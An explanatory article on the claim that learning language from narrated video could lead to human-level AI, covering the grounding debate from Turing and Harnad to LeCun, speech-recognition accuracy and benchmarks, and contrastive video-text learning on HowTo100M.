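# Language grounded in video and everyday objects as a route to human-level AI

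## The claim, its terms and who has made it

The idea that a machine should learn language by looking at what its words name is about as old as research on artificial intelligence (AI). In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing suggested two ways to start building a thinking machine. One was to begin with a very abstract activity such as chess. The other was to give the machine "the best sense organs that money can buy" and teach it English as people teach a child: "Things would be pointed out and named." Turing did not know which was better and thought researchers should try both.

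Today's version of Turing's suggestion to start with sense organs uses video. Cameras replace the eyes, and people who talk while they cook or repair a bicycle replace the teacher. Researchers who favour this approach argue that a machine will understand language as people do only if its words connect to such scenes. Most of the AI industry has instead trained its machines mainly on enormous amounts of text, an approach Turing did not list.

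Turing himself was less attached to eyes than the passage about sense organs suggests. A few pages earlier he proposed writing a program that resembles a child's mind and then educating it, and he remarked that such a child machine might have no legs and possibly no eyes. This did not worry him much. Helen Keller, the deaf and blind American writer, showed to his satisfaction that education can work as long as teacher and pupil have some way to communicate in both directions. (Keller learned her first words through touch, so her case counts against a need for eyes more than against a need for contact with things.)

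### The terms

Human-level AI is a system that can do roughly the full range of mental work people can do. Writers differ on whether that range includes seeing and handling things. Turing left them out. In his imitation game, now better known as the Turing test, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with an unseen person and an unseen machine and tries to tell which is which. He liked that this drew "a fairly sharp line between the physical and the intellectual capacities". He also guessed that the brain uses most of its storage for visual impressions and very little for the higher kinds of thinking. He thought a machine with a billion binary digits of storage, half his figure for the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, ought to play the game well, "at any rate against a blind man".

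The psychologist Stevan Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, described a stricter "Total Turing Test", in which the machine must also tell objects apart, name them and handle them as people do. A machine that cannot see fails Harnad's test, so under that test the claim that human-level AI needs sight is true by definition. The claim is substantive only if human-level AI is judged on work that a person could deliver through a keyboard, such as a legal brief or a proof.

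Grounding means tying words to things outside language, such as sights, sounds and actions. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) similarly says that the meaning of many words lies in our experience with the world. A child has grounded "cup" when she can pick one out on a crowded table. Some writers use the term more strictly, requiring that a machine's words mean something to the machine itself and not only to the people who read them. Alberts (2020), in *Not cheating on the Turing Test*, also separates a stronger from a weaker reading. She argues that building the stronger one into a machine is problematic in both theory and practice, then asks what the weaker one would require.

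A language model is a neural network (a large web of adjustable numerical connections) that learns to predict the next piece of text. During training, the network is given some words and assigns a probability to every possible next word. The training program compares these probabilities with the word that actually came next, adjusts the connections slightly to reduce the error, and repeats the process over the whole body of text. *Extending Machine Language Models toward Human-Level Language Understanding* (McClelland, Hill and colleagues, 2020) uses a short story to show why this is difficult. John puts beer in a cooler and goes out to play volleyball. While he is away, someone takes the beer out. John comes back thirsty, opens the cooler and discovers that the beer is "gone". If the person had taken the ice instead, the last word would be "warm". To predict the word reliably, a network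 needs some record of what happened to the beer, which is one reason to take next-word prediction seriously.

Next-word prediction is a form of self-supervised learning, in which a system learns by predicting hidden parts of its data, without human labels. The language model BERT was trained this way, by restoring words that its builders had removed or swapped in a passage. The method also applies to video, where a network learns to predict the hidden part of a clip. Much of video's appeal as training material is that nobody has to label the footage.

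A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks that researchers use to compare systems. In one benchmark, LAMBADA, the system must supply the missing last word of a passage, much as in the story of the beer.

### The argument

Different researchers have defended different parts of the case for video. Put together, it has four premises:

1. Much of language is about people acting on things.
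2. People seldom write down much of what they know about such scenes, but a camera can record it.
3. Speech recognition (software that turns recorded speech into text) supplies the words that go with the sight.
4. Other abilities, abstract ones included, depend on the common sense that a system gains this way.

The claim is that a machine could reach human-level AI by learning from narrated video, in which someone talks about what is being shown.

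The premise about subject matter is strongest for children. Roy (2005), in *Grounding words in perception and action*, notes that early language is mostly about objects and activities in the child's immediate surroundings. Adults talk about much more, though often in physical words, as when a news story describes the economy as reaching "rock bottom". Harnad (2024), in *Language Writ Large*, points out that you can point at a cat but not at an "if", and he exempts such grammatical words from grounding. By his count they make up at most 5% of the vocabulary, although they occur constantly.

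The usual term for the premise about unwritten knowledge is reporting bias. In *Experience Grounds Language*, Bisk, Holtzman and colleagues (2020) explain that people leave a great deal unsaid because they assume others see and hear what they do. McClelland and colleagues give a two-sentence example in which John spreads jam on bread and the knife had been in poison. A reader concludes at once that there is now poison on the bread and that John may die if he eats it, though neither sentence contains this. A silent film could convey the whole situation.

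For a long time, speech recognition did not work well enough for this kind of research. Deb Roy and his team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) wired his home with cameras and microphones and recorded his son from birth to the age of three. He put the total at roughly 90,000 hours of video and 140,000 hours of audio. *Predicting the birth of a spoken word* (Brandon Roy, Frank and colleagues, 2015) reports that when the team tried automatic transcription on the family's talk, fewer than 20% of the results were accurate. So people transcribed nearly 90% of the recordings for the period they studied, with software to speed the work, producing about eight million words. Nobody could transcribe the video on the internet this way. By 2020, Bisk and colleagues judged both speech recognition and computer vision mature enough for such research.

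The last premise is the boldest. McClelland and colleagues propose building the understanding of abstract language on an understanding of concrete situations. They support this by noting that abstract words draw on concrete ones. "Career" is related to "path", for example, and people "grasp" ideas as well as objects. This is a plausible account of how people acquire abstract ideas, but it is weaker as a claim about machines, which may acquire their abilities in a different order. Chess, Turing's other starting point, is an obvious place to look for exceptions.

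### Necessary, sufficient or merely helpful

People who accept all four premises can still disagree about what follows from them. Some hold that grounding in video is necessary for human-level AI. Others hold only that it is sufficient, so a system that learns from enough narrated video will get there, though other routes may also work. The most modest position is that video helps, and a system trained on it will need less data or make fewer odd mistakes.

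These positions depend on different evidence. If a model that had only ever processed text could do the full range of mental work, grounding would not be necessary for human-level AI. It could still be sufficient, because the success of one route doesn't rule out another. It might also still be helpful, since the same model might have reached that level with a tenth of the resources if it had also learned from pictures.

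Suppose instead that a company trains a system on all existing narrated video and the system still cannot plan a week's work. That failure would be evidence against the claim that grounding language in video is sufficient for human-level AI, but not against the claim that it is necessary.

Refuting the claim that video helps requires comparing the same system, on the same budget, with and without video. If the two versions performed equally well all the way up to human level, that would also refute the claim that video is necessary, because removing it would have made no difference. This is the only case where settling one position also settles another.

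The premises also support the three positions unequally. The necessity claim holds only if the missing knowledge is absent from text altogether, even in indirect form. But the premise is only that people *seldom* write it down, and it may still appear thousands of times in a body of text the size of the internet. The sufficiency claim holds only if nothing else is missing once a system has sight and words. The helpfulness claim follows from the premises with little or no further assumption.

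### Who has held which version

Harnad's 1990 paper gave the debate its vocabulary. He criticized the theory that thinking is the manipulation of symbols by rules based only on the symbols' shapes. He asked readers to imagine having to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Every entry would lead to more characters, never to a meaning. In a footnote, he extended the point to all of Chinese literature and anything else that people can write down in symbols.

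Harnad's remedy was to build meaning "from the ground up". The system first forms sensory copies of what it sees, such as the many shapes a horse casts on the eye, which let it tell one horse from another. It then learns which features reliably separate horses from mules and everything else, and attaches the name "horse" to those features. Harnad thought neural networks suited this learning step. Once the system has learned "horse" and "stripes", it can learn "zebra" from words alone, as a horse with stripes, and recognise its first zebra on sight. So even on Harnad's account, most vocabulary can come through language, provided that a base of words is learned through the senses.

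Another footnote in Harnad's 1990 paper restricts the grounding problem to modelling minds. If symbols alone produced all the performance that engineers wanted, he saw no reason to demand that the symbols mean anything to the machine, though he suspected that grounding would bring gains, especially in robotics and machine vision. *Language Writ Large* takes the same position. Harnad admits he is surprised by what ChatGPT can do but still denies that it understands, because it lacks direct sensorimotor grounding. Benchmark scores cannot refute that view, and the view is of limited use in predicting performance. It is also unsettled whether his argument covers today's systems. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that he aimed it only at symbolic AI, which language models are not, and that he was hopeful of a solution.

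Bisk and colleagues sorted language research into five "world scopes", according to how much of the world a learner has access to. The narrowest is the corpus, a modest collection of text that linguists have often marked up by hand. The second is the internet, which at its limit would include everything anyone has ever written. Perception adds sights and sounds, embodiment adds the ability to act and see what happens, and the social scope adds other people, whose reactions teach a speaker what effects words have.

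They show how the scopes differ by asking whether an orange is more like a baseball or a banana. A learner with only a corpus gets little more than that all three are nouns for things one can hold. A learner with access to the internet may also pick up that oranges and baseballs both roll. A learner that watches video can notice how much each gives when squeezed, but will probably misjudge the force involved, since people treat baseballs so much more roughly. A learner with hands finds that the orange and the baseball are alike in weight and texture, and that the orange and the banana both have peel and can be eaten. For the social scope, they borrow the philosopher J. L. Austin's example of the word "BULL" painted on a fence. A reader has to work out that someone put it there as a warning, and that the bull is on the other side.

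The authors summarized this in three slogans: you can't learn language from the radio (by which they meant the internet), from a television, or by yourself. They gave a test for each. A learner does not count as using perception if it could succeed at its task without perceiving anything. It does not count as embodied if someone could list all its possible actions and their consequences in advance. It has not reached the social scope unless its goals require cooperation with a human.

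The slogan about television is a problem for the video route because Bisk and colleagues hold that perception is necessary but not enough. They thought a system with endless hours of video should be able to judge whether a car will fit through a tunnel, but would likely fail to say whether a ceramic or a paper plate makes the better frisbee, because it had never thrown either. These predictions could be wrong. If a system trained mainly on text answered the frisbee question and many variations on it, that would be evidence that the scopes do not mark the limits of what a machine can learn from each source.

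Roy's work offers the clearest early evidence that sight helps in learning words. His CELL program was given recordings of six mothers playing with babies who could not yet talk, paired with video of the toys. It kept the last five utterances in a short-term store, looked for stretches of sound that recurred while similar shapes were in view, and treated those pairings as candidate words. It then discarded pairings that looked like coincidence, such as "yeah" with a toy dog. From raw sound it learned words like "ball", "shoe" and "truck". A "blinded" version without the video lost more than half its accuracy at discovering words. The vocabulary was tiny and only one object was in view at a time, and Roy acknowledged that such models covered a small fragment of language.

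The home recordings provide similar evidence from a real child. The boy produced 679 different words between the ages of 9 and 24 months. Words tied to a distinctive place, time of day or topic tended to appear earlier, and this distinctiveness was a better predictor of when he first said a word than how often he had heard it. The study covered only one child, and the result is a correlation.

Like Bisk and colleagues, Roy thought that looking was not enough. He argued that a program that matches words to shapes cannot in principle separate "round" from "ball", because a ball is also something to throw, catch and roll. His robot Ripley, which could hand over an object on spoken request, therefore defined objects partly by what its arm could do with them. The objection is strongest against a program like CELL, whose only information about the toys was their silhouettes. Video of people throwing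 balls contains much more, though it still doesn't let the viewer feel a ball's weight.

McClelland and colleagues fit best with those who say that sight helps. They call it "part of the solution", alongside a memory for past events, and sketch a model that learns from sequences of pictures with descriptions. Their best experimental support is more about acting than watching. They describe a software agent in a simulated room that learned to lift 20 objects but practised putting only 10 of them in a particular place. It could then place the other 10 correctly on command more than 90% of the time. Versions that saw the scene from a fixed overhead view, or learned from single still images, generalised much worse. Dubova (2022) goes further in *Building Human-Like Communicative Intelligence*, calling for machines that explore, act and get feedback from people. But she limits the claim to human-like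 language, and says that most applications do not need it.

The best-known advocate today is Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award in 2018 for work on neural networks. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he left Meta to build world models and considers large language models a dead end. A world model is a learned model that predicts what will happen next in an environment, often given an action. *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* ("'Godfather of AI' Yann LeCun: next-generation AI must understand the real world", 2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports remarks he made in Seoul in October 2026. He said that language had turned out to be easy for machines but the real world had not, and gave the example that a teenager learns to drive with a few hours of practice while there is still no fully self-driving car.

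LeCun's version therefore differs from the older ones. Bisk and colleagues said that machines could not master language without seeing. LeCun more or less accepts that they can, but says they need to learn from the physical world to master everything else. Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford computer scientist who led the creation of the ImageNet picture collection, takes a related position, which she calls spatial intelligence. Both consider linking words to video less important than predicting and reasoning about space and objects, so a failure to learn words from video would barely weaken their case.

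### The rival view

The main rival view, which has a philosophical form and a practical one, is that text and scale are enough. The philosophical form is a direct reply to Harnad. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) concludes that meanings "may very well be grounded in other symbols". On this view, a dictionary that defines words only by other words can still convey meaning, because the pattern of relations among the words is itself a kind of meaning.

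The practical form needs no theory of meaning, only evidence that models keep gaining abilities as they grow. Alberts traces the view that statistical methods will suffice back at least to work by Joanna Bryson in 2001, long before anyone could test it at scale. Dubova gives model sizes from the years when this view took over. OpenAI's language model GPT-2 had 1.5 billion adjustable connections and trained on 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Its successor, GPT-3, had 175 billion connections and trained on 499 billion tokens.

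A 2020 paper by Bisk and colleagues looked at the same models' scores on the LAMBADA test. Three models with 1.5, 8.3 and 17 billion connections scored within a few points of one another, all under 68%. A tenfold increase to 175 billion added 8 points and left a quarter of the test unsolved. Bisk and colleagues concluded that progress from text was flattening and that further gains would have to come from other sources, including perception. McClelland and colleagues suspected the same.

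The flattening did not happen, and LeCun now acknowledges that language models do very well at programming and mathematics. He says this is because both consist of fairly predictable sequences, whereas most information about the physical world is much harder to predict than language.

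## Turning recorded speech into words

Unlike LeCun's plan, the older plan needs words attached to the video, and it gets them from speech recognition. The recognition must be robust enough to work when the microphone is across the kitchen, the extractor fan is on and a child interrupts. Bisk and colleagues judged the technology mature in 2020, though how far that holds depends on the recording.

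### From sound wave to sentence

A microphone turns sound into a list of numbers, each giving the air pressure at one instant. Whisper, a speech recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022, takes in 16,000 of these numbers for every second of sound. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes how Whisper processes them.

First, the software cuts the recording into overlapping slices 25 milliseconds long, starting a new one every 10 milliseconds. For each slice it measures how much energy the sound has in each of 80 bands, from low pitch to high. The result is a spectrogram, usually drawn with time running across and pitch running upwards. A hissing "s" appears as a smear near the top, and a vowel as a few dark bars lower down. Whisper works on 30 seconds at a time, so its input is a grid of 3,000 slices by 80 bands.

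A neural network called the encoder turns this grid into 1,500 embeddings, one for every 20 milliseconds. Each embedding is a list of numbers that represents a moment of sound in its context, and similar moments get similar lists. A second network, the decoder, then writes the transcript one piece of a word at a time. Like a language model, it predicts each piece from the text so far, but it also uses the embeddings. Because "to", "too" and "two" sound the same, it has to use the neighbouring words to tell which one the speaker meant. The decoder can also output time markers, accurate to 20 milliseconds, which software can use to match a phrase to the right frames of a video.

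Engineers train the two networks end to end, adjusting both at once to bring the decoder's predictions closer to existing transcripts. They don't give the networks a list of speech sounds or a pronunciation dictionary.

*A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (2026) lists the three parts of older speech recognisers: an acoustic model that maps audio to speech sounds, a pronunciation model that maps those sounds to spelling, and a language model that judges which words are likely to follow one another. For decades the acoustic model was usually built around a hidden Markov model, a statistical model of a process that moves through states nobody can observe directly. In speech, the hidden states are stages of a sound, and the observable data are the spectra of short slices of audio. The word "set" has three sounds, each with a beginning, a middle and an end, so a speaker passes through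 nine states in order, staying longer in some of them when speaking slowly.

The recogniser then searched for the word sequence W that best accounted for the sound A, by making this product as large as possible:

P(A | W) × P(W)

The first factor is the probability of that sound if someone spoke those words. The second is the probability that anyone would say those words, which the language model estimated by counting how often short sequences of words appeared in a body of text. The system could therefore recognize a likely phrase even when the speaker mumbled a syllable.

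By 2016 neural networks did most of the work in speech recognisers, but the recognisers were still built from separate parts. *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) describes one of the last major systems of this kind, built at Microsoft. It had 9,000 sound states and a vocabulary of about 30,000 words, and it merged the answers of several complete recognisers. Its accuracy depended heavily on knowledge of text. For one of its networks, better language models cut the errors on a telephone test from 8.6% of words to 6.6%, with no change to how the system processed the sound.

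A single network is simpler to build, but it can make a new kind of error. Whisper's decoder can write any sentence, including one that nobody spoke, whereas the old systems could output only words from their list, matched to stretches of sound. Many of Whisper's training transcripts gave the speaker's name, so early versions inserted plausible names that were almost always wrong. OpenAI fixed this with a short extra round of training on transcripts without names.

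### Counting the errors

The standard measure is the word error rate. It compares the machine's transcript with a reference transcript and counts the words substituted (S), deleted (D) and inserted (I), then divides by the number of words in the reference (N):

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

Suppose a cook says, "Now put the chopped onions in the pan with butter", which is ten words, and the machine writes, "Now put the chopped onion in pan with the butter". It got one word wrong ("onion"), dropped one ("the" before "pan") and added one ("the" before "butter"), so its word error rate is 3/10, or 30%. Because added words count as errors, the rate can exceed 100% when the machine writes far more than anyone said.

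That transcript would not mislead a cook. If the machine had written "without butter" and got everything else right, its word error rate would have been 10%, but the dish would be different. Word error rate gives every word the same weight, so it can hide important mistakes. In *Voice Code Bench joins the Open ASR Leaderboard*, Zhong and Bezzam (2026) evaluate recognisers on 300 workplace recordings containing 1,482 items that have to be exactly right, such as phone numbers and file paths. Two recognisers had word error rates near 10%, but one preserved 87% of these items and the other 79%.

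The error rate also counts harmless differences in style as mistakes. Testers therefore strip out punctuation, capitals and fillers such as "um" before scoring, and Radford and colleagues found that this could halve the error rate on some tests. For learning from video, the most important words are those that name the things and actions on screen. In the telephone tests, most mistakes by both people and machines involved small words like "I", "it" and "and", so the overall error rate probably makes those transcripts look worse for this purpose than they are.

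### The claim of human parity

In 1969, the Bell Labs engineer John Pierce attacked the field of speech recognition in print. In 2016, Xiong and colleagues at Microsoft announced that their system could transcribe recorded telephone conversations as accurately as humans. They tested it on Switchboard, a set of calls in which strangers discuss an assigned topic, and CallHome, in which friends and relatives talk about whatever they like.

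Researchers had long cited 4% as the human error rate for transcription, but Xiong and colleagues traced the figure to a "personal communication" and measured it again. Microsoft already sent recordings to a commercial transcription firm every week, so they included the test calls in one week's batch without comment. One person transcribed each call and a second corrected it. The transcribers got 5.9% of words wrong on Switchboard and 11.3% on CallHome, compared with 5.8% and 11.0% for Microsoft's speech recognition system.

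IBM's researchers thought Microsoft's error rates for human transcribers looked high. For *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017), Saon, Kurata and colleagues hired three transcribers and a senior checker, who played each recording several times. The best transcriber had an error rate of 5.1% on Switchboard and 6.8% on CallHome. IBM's system, which was better than Microsoft's, scored 5.5% and 10.3%. So it came close to careful transcribers on Switchboard's conversations between strangers, but was well behind them on CallHome's conversations between family members. Much of the gap between the Microsoft and IBM human error rates on CallHome came from omitted words. For example, Microsoft's transcribers left out "I" 73 times, and IBM's best transcriber left it out 20 times.

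Saon and colleagues also found that 36 of the 40 speakers in the Switchboard test appeared in the machines' training data. This gave the machines an advantage on those voices that they did not have on CallHome.

*The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System* (2017) attributes IBM's lower human error rate to a more elaborate process, in which transcribers listened more and had access to the surrounding conversation. Microsoft's improved system reached a 5.1% error rate on Switchboard that year, level with IBM's best transcriber. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025) points out that people also wrote the reference transcripts for these calls, so part of any measured error is disagreement between two people about unclear speech. The 2016 result is best read as parity with professionals doing routine work, on calls between strangers, in a test that favoured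 the machine.

### Whisper

A speech recogniser that does very well on one set of recordings may do badly on another. Radford and colleagues cite LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings. A 2015 system transcribed it as accurately as people did, and by 2021 the best error rate had fallen to 1.4%. But on other recordings, recognisers trained on LibriSpeech made about twice as many errors as a person.

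OpenAI addressed this problem by gathering more varied audio. It collected 680,000 hours from the internet that already had transcripts, in many languages and from many kinds of microphones. Transcript quality varied, so the team removed as many as it could that looked like the output of other speech recognisers. *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025) treats the outcome as evidence that scale and variety can replace careful curation.

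Radford and colleagues compared Whisper with a system trained on audiobooks. Both got 2.7% of words wrong on clean LibriSpeech readings, but across the 13 other tests the audiobook system averaged 29.3% and Whisper, which was not trained on data from those tests, averaged 12.8%. On a varied set of 25 broadcasts, calls and meetings, Whisper's error rate was within a fraction of a percentage point of that of services using only human transcribers. It did much worse when the microphone was far away. In recorded meetings, it got 16.9% of words wrong from headsets and 36.4% from a single microphone in the room.

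More data helped some languages more than others. In English, going from 54,000 hours to the full collection lowered the error rate by only one more percentage point. Across languages, the error rate halved for every sixteenfold increase in training audio. By that rule, a language with 1/256 as much audio as another would have four times the error rate.

### How accurate recognition is in 2026

The Open ASR Leaderboard is the nearest thing to a common scoreboard for automatic speech recognition (ASR). *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares 86 systems, with results updated to March 2026. The best system averaged a word error rate of 5.42% on short English clips from audiobooks, meetings, talks and financial calls, against 7.44% for the latest large Whisper model. The lowest error rate was 7.32% on long English recordings and 2.67% on German, French, Italian,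 Spanish and Portuguese, where the test speech is mostly read aloud.

Google's Gemini 3.5 Transcribe took fifth place in August on a separate index run by the independent tester Artificial Analysis, with a word error rate of 2.6% (24/7 Wall St., *Google Gemini 3.5 Transcribe lands #5*, 2026). A month later the Chinese company StepFun took first place with 1.7%, down from 4.7% for its previous model (24/7 Wall St., *StepFun's StepAudio 3 ASR takes the top non-streaming speech-to-text spot*, 2026). That index uses different recordings, so the 1.7% and 5.42% figures are not directly comparable. Public tests can also become less reliable over time because developers can train on them. Appen (2026), the company that had supplied IBM's transcribers, contributed private recordings to the leaderboard and listed such training among the ways developers game these rankings.

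A researcher can't tell from averages of this kind what to expect from a particular video. Several newer tests vary the conditions. In *FFASR*, Saini, Bezzam and colleagues (2026) recorded 15 people, 13 of them non-native speakers, reading English sentences in an echo-free chamber. They simulated how each recording would sound in 14 furnished rooms, with the speaker about four metres away on average and three levels of background noise, and tested 15 leading recognisers on the results. *GigaSpeechBench* (2026) tests commercial systems on about ten hours of real English recordings in each of 12 subject areas. *PAREDA* (2026) uses research discussions among speakers with different accents. DrivenData's *Speech Recognition for Early Learning* reports on open models that the company built from the winning entries in a competition on children's speech. For languages with little training audio,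 *Benchmarking and Domain Adaptation of Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) tests recognisers on three languages of Ghana, using Bible readings and recordings of young people on health topics.

| Kind of speech | Word error rate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Read aloud, best system | about 2% | *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* |
| Spontaneous, best system | 5–12% | *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* |
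| Read aloud, close microphone, average of 15 systems | 4.4% | Saini and colleagues |
| The same, distant microphone, little noise | 10.1% | Saini and colleagues |
| The same, distant microphone, moderate noise | 20.5% | Saini and colleagues |
| The same, distant microphone, heavy noise | 41.3% | Saini and colleagues |
| Real English recordings, by subject area | 6–30% | *GigaSpeechBench* |
| Dinner parties with several talkers (Whisper, 2022) | 25.5% | Radford and colleagues |
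| Indian and Australian accents (Whisper) | about 10% and 18% | *PAREDA* |
| Children aged 3–4 | 31% | DrivenData |
| Children aged 5–11 | 10–11% | DrivenData |
| Dagbani, Ewe and Twi, specialised models | 54–75% | *Benchmarking and Domain Adaptation of Automatic Speech Recognition* |

Distance from the microphone and background noise raise error rates the most for English. With a close microphone, all 15 systems that Saini and colleagues compared got between 3.8% and 5.4% of words wrong. In heavy noise, where the speech ranged from slightly weaker than the background to four times as strong, the best system got 28% wrong and the worst 57%. The smallest versions of Whisper, which the team also tested, had error rates above 100% because they filled noisy stretches with repeated phrases and invented sentences. For someone collecting words to match with pictures, an invented sentence is worse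 than a gap. *Talking to Robots* (Pekarek Rosin, Gachot and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar spread among four recognisers with near-identical benchmark scores, including in how often they invented text.

The evidence on overlapping speech is older and thinner. *Moravec's Paradox* (2025) describes machine transcripts of it as largely unintelligible, often a blend of both speakers, although accuracy rose a good deal when software separated the voices first. In the same study, which had only nine listeners, people still caught 80% of the key words when the noise was as loud as the speech, while the machine's error rate in heavy noise was above 80%.

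Accent seems to matter less than it once did, at least in careful speech. Most of the readers Saini and colleagues recorded were not native speakers, and the recognisers' error rate still averaged 4.4%, though an annotator had lowered that figure by discarding a quarter of the recordings for slips and mispronunciations. Speed matters more. *PAREDA* tested Whisper on clips played at one and a half times the normal rate, and the share of words it got wrong rose from about 18% to 26% in the Australian samples and from 10% to 15% in the Indian ones.

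Speech recognition is much less accurate in less-used languages. Even models built specifically for Dagbani, Ewe and Twi got more than half the words wrong, on samples of 50 clips. Greek has millions of speakers and a long written tradition, yet *Building a Production Greek-English Speech Recognizer* (2026) reports error rates of 25.9% on noisy Greek recordings and 14.2% on noisy English ones. Accuracy is far better among the larger languages. Microsoft released a model in December 2026 that covers 65 languages, and DoNews' *微软发布MAI Transcribe 2.5语音识别模型* ("Microsoft releases the MAI Transcribe 2.5 speech recognition model") reports an average error rate of 4.5% on a multilingual test of sentences read aloud.

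Speech recognition is reliable for videos made to be watched, in a widely spoken language, with the narrator near the microphone. Cooking lessons and repair guides mostly fit that description. Recognition is much less reliable for recordings of ordinary life, which are closest to how a child learns to talk. Roy's home recordings used distant microphones and captured two parents, a nanny and a toddler, which combines several of the worst conditions in the table. A modern recogniser would surely beat the 20% accuracy his team got, but DrivenData's results don't cover children under three, and the recordings of his son stopped at that age.

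### Transcripts as training text

Transcripts can be paired with the pictures from their videos, but their first large-scale use was to train language models on the words alone. In April 2024 *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI, running short of good English text, had used Whisper to transcribe more than a million hours of YouTube videos and trained its language model GPT-4 on the words. It reported that Google had also transcribed YouTube videos to train its models. YouTube's rules forbid using its videos for applications independent of the site, and some OpenAI employees had discussed whether the project broke those rules.

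At an ordinary speaking rate of about 150 words a minute, a million hours of speech comes to nine billion words. That is about a thousand times what Roy's team transcribed, but only around 2% of the text used to train GPT-3. The transcripts are valuable because they recover some of the knowledge that people seldom write down. A plumber who would never write an article may explain a leaking joint well on camera.

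Transcribing speech is now cheap. IBM's transcribers needed 12 to 14 hours for a first pass through each hour of speech. Microsoft's *MAI-Transcribe-2.5* (2026) costs 10 cents per hour of audio, so a million hours would cost about $100,000.

A model that learns from these transcripts is still trained mainly on text. When the plumber says "hold it like this", the transcript records the words but not the position of the hand. Training on transcripts therefore doesn't support the video route's case for learning from images, but it weakens one of the route's premises, because some of what people say aloud but don't write down can reach a machine without any pictures.

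### Models that take in sound directly

A transcript also loses the speaker's tone, which can make "You're using that knife" a remark, a question or a warning. It loses timing too, unless the recogniser adds time markers. Timing matters because a pause or an "oops" is often the best clue that something on screen has just gone wrong.

Even fillers carry information. Xiong and colleagues found that their system's most common error was confusing "uh", which signals that the speaker means to go on, with "uh-huh", which tells the other person to go on. The system made this error 45 times on the CallHome calls, compared with 5 times for human transcribers. Current scoring removes such fillers before counting errors, so getting them right doesn't improve a model's leaderboard score.

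The alternative is to feed the sound directly to the language model. An encoder turns the recording into embeddings, as in Whisper, and the language model receives these alongside, or instead of, written words. Part of this design is now common in transcription. In Srivastav and colleagues' results, six of the ten most accurate English systems use a decoder pretrained on large amounts of text, though they still produce a transcript. OpenAI went further in May 2024 with GPT-4o, a single network that handled text, images and sound and could answer in speech. ChatGPT's earlier voice feature had chained three models: one transcribed the user's speech, one wrote a reply in text and one read it aloud. OpenAI said the middle model could not detect tone, multiple speakers or background noise.

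Giving a language model the audio directly is the better fit for learning language from video, because the network receives each word along with how and when the speaker said it. This approach does not yet make recognition robust. Saini and colleagues found that large language models with speech input held up better in noise than compact recognisers, but ran far slower than real time in their setup. In the Ghanaian tests, two of Google's general-purpose Gemma models, which accept sound directly, did much worse than the specialised recognisers, with error rates from 97% to 337%.

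## Learning what words refer to from narrated video

Speech recognition can detect when someone says "whisk" in a cooking video, but it does not connect the word to the picture. The screen may show a wire tool, a bowl, two hands and an apron, and "whisk" could name the tool or what the cook is doing with it. Given enough videos, a system can learn both uses without labels by finding what tends to be on screen when people say the word and absent when they don't.

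### Training matching pairs to agree

The software cuts a video into clips a few seconds long and attaches to each clip the words the narrator spoke during it. One neural network turns the clip into an embedding, and another turns the words into an embedding of the same length. Training adjusts both networks so that a clip and its own words get similar embeddings, while the clip and words from other clips get dissimilar ones. This is contrastive learning, and it needs no labels because the timing of the speech shows which words go with which clip.

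For one clip, the usual loss (the number that training tries to make small) is:

loss = −log[exp(s₊/τ) / Σ exp(s/τ)]

- s is the similarity between the clip's embedding and the embedding of one sentence. A common measure is the cosine, which is 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated.
- s₊ is the similarity between the clip and its own sentence.
- Σ means adding up over every sentence in the comparison, including the clip's own.
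- exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x, and log is the natural logarithm.
- τ, the temperature, is a small positive number. The smaller it is, the more the loss magnifies differences in similarity.

The fraction in the brackets is the probability that the system picks the right sentence for the clip. Suppose a clip of someone beating eggs has a similarity of 0.5 with its own sentence, "whisk the eggs", 0.3 with "pour in the milk" and 0.1 with "sand the edges". With τ = 0.1, the three exponentials are e⁵ ≈ 148.4, e³ ≈ 20.1 and e¹ ≈ 2.7. The probability of the right match is 148.4 / 171.2, or about 0.87, and the loss is about 0.14. With τ = 1, the same similarities give a probability of 0.40 and a loss of 0.91.

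Training then raises the 0.5 and lowers the other two. It pushes "pour in the milk" away about seven times as hard as "sand the edges", because the system is more likely to confuse that sentence with the right one. Most systems also compare in the other direction, choosing among clips for a given sentence.

The networks can learn very little about "whisk" from one pair, since the clip of the eggs also shows a bowl and an apron. But bowls and aprons appear with thousands of other sentences, while loops of wire and fast circular stirring appear mostly with "whisk". The networks can keep the loss low across all the clips only if their embeddings capture the wire and the stirring. Psychologists call this cross-situational learning. Roy's CELL program did something similar with toys and recurring stretches of sound, on a far smaller scale.

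### HowTo100M and the problem of talk about other things

In *HowTo100M*, Miech, Zhukov and colleagues (2019) gathered enough narrated video to try this at scale. They selected 23,611 tasks from the instruction site WikiHow that involve doing something physical, and searched YouTube for each one. This gave them 1.22 million videos lasting 134,472 hours, or about 15 years. They then cut the videos wherever a subtitle line began or ended, producing 136 million clips averaging about four seconds.

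The team deliberately left out abstract tasks, such as choosing a gift or ending a toxic relationship, and verbs such as "accept" and "feel". So the collection is strong on the concrete vocabulary that the video route starts from, but has little of the abstract language that a system would build on it, according to the route's fourth premise.

Even in how-to videos, people often talk about things that are not on screen. They tell stories, describe a step before or after showing it, or ask viewers to subscribe. In a manual check of 400 random pairs of clips and narration, 51% had at least one mentioned object or action visible in the clip. This criterion is lenient, because a pair counts even if the only match is a spoon.

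Their system used vision networks that other researchers had already trained on human-labelled pictures and video, and word embeddings from news text. It also used an older loss, which requires only that the right sentence score at least 0.1 higher than each wrong one. In the example above, the right sentence scores 0.5 and the wrong one 0.3, so this loss would be zero and the system would learn nothing more from the clip.

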